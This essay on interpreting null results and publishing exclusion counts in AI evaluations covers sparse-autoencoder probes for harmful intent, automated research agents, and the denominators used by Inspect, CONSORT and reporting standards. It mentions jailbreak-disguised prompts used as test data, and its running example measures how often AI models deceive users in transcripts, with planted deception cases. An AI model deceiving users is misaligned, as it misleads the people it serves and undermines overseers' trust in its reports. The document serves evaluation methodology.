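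Planting can also reveal flaws in a method that looks rigorous. In *What Survives Control Calibration?*, Uyar tested a strict rule for deciding whether a neural network carries out a proposed algorithm. One requirement is that the explanation predict the network's behaviour better than deliberately spurious explanations of similar complexity. Uyar applied the rule to 120 candidate explanations in each of three settings, one of which was the language model GPT-2 small, and none passed.

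One of the three settings was an artificial system that Uyar had built, so the true explanation was known. The rule rejected that explanation too, because its measured advantage over the spurious ones was exactly zero. The rule's rejections elsewhere therefore give no reason to doubt the explanations it rejected, and the result isn't evidence that GPT-2 small uses none of the proposed algorithms. Uyar presents the result as a failure of this particular rule, not as proof that such explanations are impossible, and also reports that 28 of the 120 candidates for GPT-2 small could not be evaluated. The work is self-published by an independent researcher, and one planted explanation is a small test, but it is enough to show that the rule can reject a correct explanation.

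### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Planting is harder when nobody knows what the right answer looks like, as with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites those activations as a combination of simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept the model uses. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals.

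In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind couldn't check SAE features directly because they had no list of a model's true concepts. They therefore tried SAEs on a practical task, detecting whether a user's prompt has harmful intent. They compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. They expected the linear probe to do well on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar ones, they expected a classifier using only a few SAE features to do better, because it would pick out the relevant concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

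The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts, checked them on 1,014 similar ones, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. They disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, additions meant to get around a model's refusals, and reserved two of the six jailbreaks for the final test. They also made some alarming prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. The model was Google's Gemma 2 9B.

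The score was the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A classifier using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training prompts. One using about 20 features handled familiar prompts but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what was predicted.

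### Where the fault could lie

The linear probe partly served as a positive control here. Its score of 0.999 shows that the activations contained the information and that the labels were consistent enough to learn from, so missing information or inconsistent labels can't explain why the SAEs did worse. But that score left almost no room for improvement, so the test could hardly have shown that SAEs were better.

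The team also tested whether the original SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on general text rather than on the model's conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower with the further-trained SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs had lost relevant information.

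That still left several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some altogether. They may also have represented accidental patterns as well as the real signal, so that a classifier was as likely to rely on one as the other. Smith and colleagues guess that the cause is a mixture of these. The failed prediction also cast doubt on the reasoning behind it, and they are now less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

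The team nevertheless decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It called the harmful-intent test disheartening but not enough on its own to justify a change of direction. Other groups had also found negative results when they used SAEs to classify inputs, remove knowledge from models and steer their behaviour, and the few successes against proper baselines were mostly in niche settings. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines. That is a reasonable basis for deciding what to work on next, which takes less evidence than showing that a method can't work. Smith and colleagues say explicitly that they don't consider SAEs useless.

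The researchers had found one use for SAEs. An SAE feature that responded to question marks helped them notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well just by detecting punctuation. They removed such patterns before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. The test was therefore slightly unfair to SAEs, although the team thinks simpler methods might have found the same problem.

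### Replies and later evidence

One commenter on the post objected that the task starts from a human definition of harm, whereas SAEs are supposed to find the concepts that the model uses, which may be slightly different. A linear probe trained on the human labels is then almost bound to win. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. This is a fair criticism of any claim that SAEs fail to describe the model's concepts. It is a weaker defence of SAEs as a tool for detecting harmful intent, because the people using such a tool want it to apply their own definition of harm.

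Another reply came from a researcher who had used SAEs to remove a known bias from a classifier without labelled examples of the bias. This researcher had expected only rough help with particular problems, not a complete and accurate account of a model's workings, and so had less reason to change course. The researcher conceded that people who did expect a complete account probably have "a big update to make".

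*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAE classifiers with standard ones across many datasets. SAEs did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. The researchers don't rule out that SAEs could be useful on other tasks. They also noted that few negative results about SAEs had been published, which makes the published successes hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts there were. A method's advantage also depends on the strength of the baseline. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers say they wanted SAEs to win, but were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

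The most direct evidence about the method comes from tests on artificial data built from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. If real features are as hard to recover, an SAE would miss any given feature about 91% of the time, and failing to find a feature for deception would be almost no evidence that the model lacks one. Artificial features may differ from those in a language model, so the 9% may not apply to real features. But this result is harder to explain away than the harmful-intent result, because the researchers knew which features were there to find.

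The linear probe detected harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B better than the SAEs the team tried. More broadly, results from several tasks and a planted test make it unlikely that current SAEs reliably recover a model's concepts. The evidence doesn't settle whether a redesigned SAE could, and Smith and colleagues say they can't yet tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones.

### Negative results from automated research

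AI agents that run experiments face the same difficulty many times a day. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), 18 models made 153 attempts to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents changed the training recipe to reduce the number of steps needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They started from 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600.

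Most changes didn't help, and Prime Intellect argues that a failure is evidence only about the recipe in which the agent tried the change. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Opus 5 retried a setting that had made no difference earlier, this time in a changed recipe, and set a new record. Positive results didn't always last either. Kimi K3 removed two components that had contributed to its previous record after another change made them useless. *The Life of a Negative Result* (2026), a commentary on these runs, lists four possible causes of a failed experiment: a wrong hypothesis, a bug, random noise and unsuitable settings. All four look the same on a chart, so the commentary recommends recording the conditions of each failure and retesting when they change.

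Prime Intellect's main negative finding is that none of its 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The company says it is hard to tell whether this reflects a real limit of the models or an effect of the set-up. The agents had no internet access and worked on a single, narrow problem with a running score. Testing skilled people under the same restrictions would help to distinguish these explanations. If they also found nothing new, the speedrun would be a poor test of originality.

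*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports another negative result, from two open-ended research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but reviewers rejected both of the resulting papers. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways, so a quirk of the first model is a less likely explanation. However, with no successes on two questions, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 78%, even if the questions were a random sample. The same team's article in AI as Normal Technology, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, therefore has a broader title than the count supports. The team's reading of the logs is stronger evidence than the count because it found specific faults, such as agents abandoning promising directions based on poor or synthetic data. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget unspent, so the result doesn't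 show what the agents could have done with all of it.

### What each null result constrains

| What was tested | What the result constrains | What it leaves untouched | What would count against the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 transcripts, no deception found; readers found 12 of 20 planted cases | Deception like the planted kind: at most about 4.1%, or 8.4% after allowing for the small planted sample | Subtler deception and other kinds of prompt | Readers finding five or fewer of the planted cases |
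| The same 120 transcripts; readers found none of the planted cases | Nothing about the model | The deception rate | This result does, for deception of the planted kind |
| SAE classifiers for harmful intent | The claim that these SAEs beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts | Exploring datasets, other tasks, redesigned SAEs | Repeated failure on planted features, or on tasks that supporters of SAEs chose in advance |
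| A strict rule for accepting explanations of GPT-2 small | The rule's ability to recognise a true explanation | Whether GPT-2 small uses any of the proposed algorithms | This result does, because the rule rejected a planted true explanation |
| 153 automated attempts to speed up training, no new method | Originality of these agents in this task without internet access | Originality in other kinds of research | Skilled people also finding nothing new under the same restrictions |
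| Two open-ended research questions, both papers rejected | The claim that these agents almost always succeed at such work | Any success rate up to 78%, and results with the full budget spent | The same reviewers rejecting good human papers on the same questions |

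## Publishing the counts and checking a published report

Readers need the counts behind the published percentage to repeat the calculations in the earlier sections. The easiest way to supply them is a table with a row for each stage where cases can drop out and a column for each model under each condition. Below, model A is the running example and model B is invented.

| Stage | Model A | Model B | Reason for the loss |
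|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 400 | 400 | |
| Run | 400 | 400 | |
| Completed | 400 | 392 | Server errors left empty files: 8 (B) |
| Inspected | 200 | 200 | Not in the random sample: 200 (A), 192 (B) |
| Scorable | 160 | 190 | Run broke off before any message to the user: 40 (A), 10 (B) |
| Usable label | 120 | 170 | Readers disagreed: 40 (A), 20 (B) |
| Positive | 18 | 24 | |

"Completed" here means that the run left a non-empty transcript, so it includes runs that broke off. The table needs a note defining the word, because another team might use it only for runs in which the agent finished its work. From "Run" to "Usable label", each count equals the one above it minus the losses listed beside it, so readers can check the arithmetic.

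Separate columns show imbalances that a total can hide. Across both models, 110 of the 400 inspected transcripts (27.5%) have no usable label, but the share is 40% for model A and 15% for model B. If the evaluators had tested each model with and without monitoring, the table would need four columns.

### What Inspect leaves out of a score

Software can fill in several of these rows. Inspect, AISI's open-source program for running evaluations, calls a case a sample. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples: a right answer, a wrong answer, an error in the scoring code and a judge's verdict that the program can't parse. The reported accuracy is 0.5, because only the right and wrong answers are counted in the denominator.

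| What happened | Default effect on the score | Where to find the count |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, or no answer in the required format | Counts as 0 | `scored_samples` |
| Empty reply or detected refusal | Usually counts as 0, depending on the scorer | `scored_samples` |
| Judge's verdict unreadable | Left out | `unscored_samples` |
| Scoring code raised an error | Left out, if the run continues | Each sample's own record |
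| Scorer returned nothing | Left out | No count |

These defaults sensibly separate the tested model's failures from the judge's. But `scored_samples` plus `unscored_samples` doesn't always equal the number of samples in the test, because neither count includes errors or missing entries.

By default, an Inspect evaluation stops at the first error, so nobody can overlook it. Inspect's *Handling Errors* describes a setting that lets the evaluation continue as long as errors don't exceed a chosen share of samples, such as 10%. Suppose a test has 500 questions, 50 end in errors and the model gets 360 right. The evaluation finishes with a warning and a score of 80% (360 of 450), whereas counting the errors as failures would give 72% (360 of 500). Another setting scores errored samples on whatever the model had produced before the error, which puts them back in the denominator.

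Repeated attempts can completely hide missing verdicts, because the program averages the attempts at each question before it counts scored and unscored samples. Suppose a test asks 100 questions twice each, and the judge fails on one of the two attempts for 30 of them. The log lists 100 scored samples and none unscored, although 30 of the 200 attempts have no verdict. Evaluators should count the individual attempts, which are still in the log.

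Retries can also affect the results. If a request to the judge fails and the evaluators have turned on sample retries, Inspect can rerun the whole sample, so the tested model writes a new answer and the judge doesn't regrade the old one. Inspect's documentation warns that if errors mostly affect certain kinds of question, retries give those questions extra chances of success. It advises evaluators to compare the results of retried samples with those of other samples.

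When a provider's content filter refuses a request, the evaluation software by default still scores the sample on whatever the agent produced. Evaluators can choose to treat these refusals as errors instead, which normally removes the samples from the denominator. Two teams could therefore run the same test with the same software and publish different rates, so the table of counts should come with the error and refusal settings.

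### Flow diagrams, inconclusive tests and outcome codes

Medical researchers have long published tables and diagrams of this kind. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current guideline for reporting randomised trials, consists of a 30-item checklist and a diagram of how participants moved through the trial. Under this guideline, researchers should report how many people they assigned to each group, how many received the intended treatment and how many entered the main analysis, along with any losses and exclusions after assignment and the reasons for them.

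The EQUATOR Network's *22a. Participant Numbers* gives two reasons to publish the counts. People who drop out are unlikely to be representative, which is also the reason for intention-to-treat analysis, and readers need to distinguish people the researchers lost from people they chose to exclude. In an AI evaluation, a run that crashed is a loss, while a run that someone removed as "unrepresentative" is an exclusion and deserves more suspicion. The page also cites a review of trials that found more thorough reporting in articles with a flow diagram, although careful authors may be more likely to include one.

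STARD, the reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, covers a problem closer to that of unreadable verdicts. It calls for authors to report how they handled inconclusive results from both the test under study and the reference test that supplies the right answer. Suppose a scan of 100 people with a disease is positive for 80, negative for 10 and inconclusive for 10. Its sensitivity is 89% if the authors exclude the inconclusive scans and 80% if they count them as missed cases. The same choice arises when a judge fails to return a verdict on some planted transcripts.

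Survey researchers also have to account for cases that may not belong in the denominator. The American Association for Public Opinion Research publishes standard codes that sort sampled households into those interviewed, those eligible but not interviewed, those whose eligibility is unknown, and those that are ineligible. Suppose a survey samples 1,000 households and gets 400 interviews and 300 refusals, and nobody knows whether the other 300 addresses are occupied. The response rate is 40% if all 300 are eligible and 57% if none are. The association names each formula, so researchers can show which denominator they used by naming the formula alongside the rate. An AI evaluation run that breaks off before the agent has a chance to deceive the user is similar to an address that may be empty, because it may not belong in the denominator either.

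### What guidance for AI evaluations asks for

Guidance for AI evaluations is much newer. In January 2026, CAISI released a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, one of the draft's three main parts covers the analysis and reporting of results. The practices are preliminary and voluntary, so the draft doesn't require anyone to publish exclusions.

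The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its own guide partly on this draft. It asks evaluators to keep full logs, report uncertainty and sort failures into categories, but doesn't ask them to publish how many cases they dropped. It also recommends, as a starting point, that evaluators adjust their prompts and settings on 70–80% of a benchmark's questions and report the score on the remaining 20–30%. With 500 questions, the final score would cover only 100 to 150. Deliberately shrinking the denominator like this is a good way to avoid fitting the prompts to the test, but the table of counts should account for the other questions.

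*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to state how many questions they tested the model on. For full credit, developers who used only part of a test must also give the original number of questions and explain how they chose the subset. The model report itself must contain this information.

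STREAM's summary checklist has no line for cases that failed during the run or that the grader couldn't score. A developer could truthfully write that the test included all 48 questions even if seven ended in errors and the score covered only 41. A strict assessor might object that the developer had tested the model on only 41, but the criterion's wording doesn't settle the matter.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest survey of actual practice. The survey applied a monitoring tool to 101,843 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of a reply. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation in the paper's format, and 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs had results from a single party. Where developers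 and outsiders had both reported a result, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them.

These percentages describe only the records the tool could collect, so a setting that a developer published only in a technical report may count as missing. They also don't measure how often evaluators omit dropped cases. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* gives newer definitions for the tool. It lists eight items for the tool's reproducibility check, none about errors or exclusions. The closest item is "test set", which a record can satisfy by naming part of a benchmark without giving any count.

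### Overlapping exclusions in a radiology benchmark

A log can contain errors about which outputs were completed. In *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, Kozłowski (2026) examined a benchmark in which five models each wrote reports on 30 chest X-ray studies with two prompts, for a planned total of 300 reports. One report was missing and two files were empty, which left 297, but the log marked the empty files as "ok", and counting them as completed gave 299. Kozłowski's software now checks that the missing, empty and non-empty files add up to the planned total (1 + 2 + 297 = 300).

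Losing three reports, only 1% of the total, removed 10% of the cases the benchmark could use to compare models case by case. Each study had 14 possible findings, and Kozłowski calls one finding in one study a block, for a total of 420 blocks. A comparison of all ten combinations of model and prompt can use a block only if every combination has a result for it. The three lost reports were for different studies, so they alone removed 42 blocks. In all, 369 complete blocks remained.

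The original analysis had instead deleted missing results from each combination separately, then cut all ten lists to the length of the shortest, 383. This gave the lists equal denominators, but they no longer contained the same cases, and after the first missing result, the same row could refer to different findings in different lists.

Kozłowski also calculated how much data would remain after removing five studies with unsuitable or undocumented images. Two of the ten combinations had to go as well, because the software had sent Claude the same prompt under both labels. The remaining 25 studies had 350 blocks. Eight had an uncertain reference label, and a missing report affected 14. Two blocks had both problems, so the number lost was

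8 + 14 − 2 = 20

which left 330. Subtracting the eight and the 14 separately would count two blocks twice and leave 328.

Authors can avoid this error by assigning each case to the first problem that applies, in a fixed order. Here, the missing report would account for 14 blocks and uncertain labels for another six. In the opposite order, uncertain labels would account for 12 and the missing report for eight. The total is the same, but the apparent importance of each reason changes, so authors should state the order or publish the overlap.

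Kozłowski declined to rank the models on the 330 blocks because the exclusions came after the defects were known and nobody had validated the automated labels against human readers. The audit withdraws the benchmark's original claims about performance and prompts.

### Checking the percentages

Readers can use a calculator to find many problems in a published report. They can start by multiplying each percentage by its stated denominator to recover the count; 15% of 120, for example, is 18. If the percentage is reported to one decimal place, this gives a single count for up to about 1,000 cases. Beyond that, several counts can round to the same percentage. For example, 96.5% of 50,461 could be any number from 48,670 to 48,720 (Reuel and colleagues give 48,698).

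If no whole number of correct answers gives the reported percentage, the discrepancy needs explaining. With 50 cases, percentages move in steps of two points, so 31 correct answers give 62% and 32 give 64%. A score of 62.3% can't come from 50 cases that each count as right or wrong. The smallest denominator that can produce it is 53, with 33 correct. Psychologists check published averages in the same way, using the GRIM test.

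An impossible percentage doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. The evaluators may have given partial credit, weighted the questions or averaged several runs, in which case the report should say so. For example, six runs of 50 questions make 300 attempts, and 187 correct out of 300 is 62.3%.

Readers should also compare the denominators in the abstract, text and tables. The *Evaluation Cards* paper gives 101,843 results in its abstract and 101,955 in its main text. It also gives 10 interviews in one place and 12 interviewees in another. The difference of 112 results is about 0.1%, far too small to affect the findings, and the collection may have grown while the team was writing.

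In the same paper, Reuel and colleagues found that scores from different parties diverged by more than their 5% threshold in 7.2% of the roughly 900 model–benchmark pairs with several reporting parties, but in 51.9% of the 181 "multi-organization metric groups". Whether a reader thinks disagreement is rare or normal might therefore depend on which figure they see.

The next step is to compare losses between models. In the table of counts, 40% of model A's inspected transcripts lost their label, compared with 15% of model B's. The EQUATOR Network considers this kind of imbalance especially indicative of bias. One reason for the losses is that transcripts broke off, which happened four times as often with model A. That difference may come from the model or from the software that ran it, and someone needs to read those transcripts to find out.

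Finally, readers can recompute the result with the lost cases counted each way.

| Inspected transcripts without a usable label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 15% | 14.1% |
| All counted as honest | 9% | 12% |
| All counted as deceptive | 49% | 27% |

Model A looks slightly worse in the first row and slightly better in the second. The two models' worst-case limits overlap, so the counts alone don't show which model deceived users more often in these transcripts. A report would be wrong to call B more honest because of the 15% and 14.1%.

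### A results paragraph rewritten

Suppose a report described the running example like this:

> We tested the model for deception in 400 runs. It deceived the user in 15% of cases, and human readers validated the labels.

A reader who multiplies 15% by 400 gets 60 deceptive runs, but the readers confirmed only 18. The following version gives the missing information:

> We planned 400 runs of the model, and each produced a transcript. Two readers examined a random sample of 200 for deception of the user, and nobody read the rest. Forty of the 200 runs ended before the model told the user anything, so we could not score them. The readers disagreed on 40 of the other 160, and we did not resolve the disagreements. Of the 120 transcripts with an agreed label, 18 were deceptive (15%, 95% interval 9% to 23%). This estimate assumes that the 80 inspected transcripts without a label resemble the 120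 with one. Without that assumption, the rate among the 200 is between 9% and 49%.

It is a coincidence that both ranges start at 9%, since the first allows for chance and the second for the missing labels.

### Objections to publishing every count

Authors may reasonably complain that this adds paperwork. Reuel and colleagues point out that forms and checklists duplicate work evaluators have already done for model reports, and that few evaluators have adopted this kind of documentation.

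Reporting the counts takes less work than most documentation, however. The complete paragraph above is about 90 words longer than the weak one, and software such as Inspect already records much of the information. McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many of its criteria. Finding out why cases failed takes longer, but evaluators need to do that anyway to know whether the score is sound. A report on five models and 20 benchmarks would need 100 columns, which belong in a downloadable file. The main text can then give the denominator for each headline result and identify the comparisons with the largest or most unequal losses.

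The more serious objection is that a table with several possible denominators lets authors choose the most flattering one. Someone promoting model B could report 14.1% against 15%, while someone promoting model A could report 9% against 12%. But authors have this choice even if they don't publish the counts, and publishing them at least lets readers discover that a different denominator reverses the order.

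Authors can limit this choice by fixing the main rate in advance. CONSORT asks trial authors to define who is included in each analysis and to say which additional analyses they planned and which they added later. AI evaluators could do the same in a dated plan published before the run. There is little public sign of this so far. The field for a link to such a plan is blank for all 635 benchmarks in the *Evaluation Cards* collection, though the format is new and few developers may have had a chance to fill it in.

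Many people will read only the abstract or a news story about it, so they won't see a table in an appendix that could correct a misleading headline. Authors should therefore give the denominator wherever they quote the percentage, as in "18 of 120 labelled transcripts (15%)".
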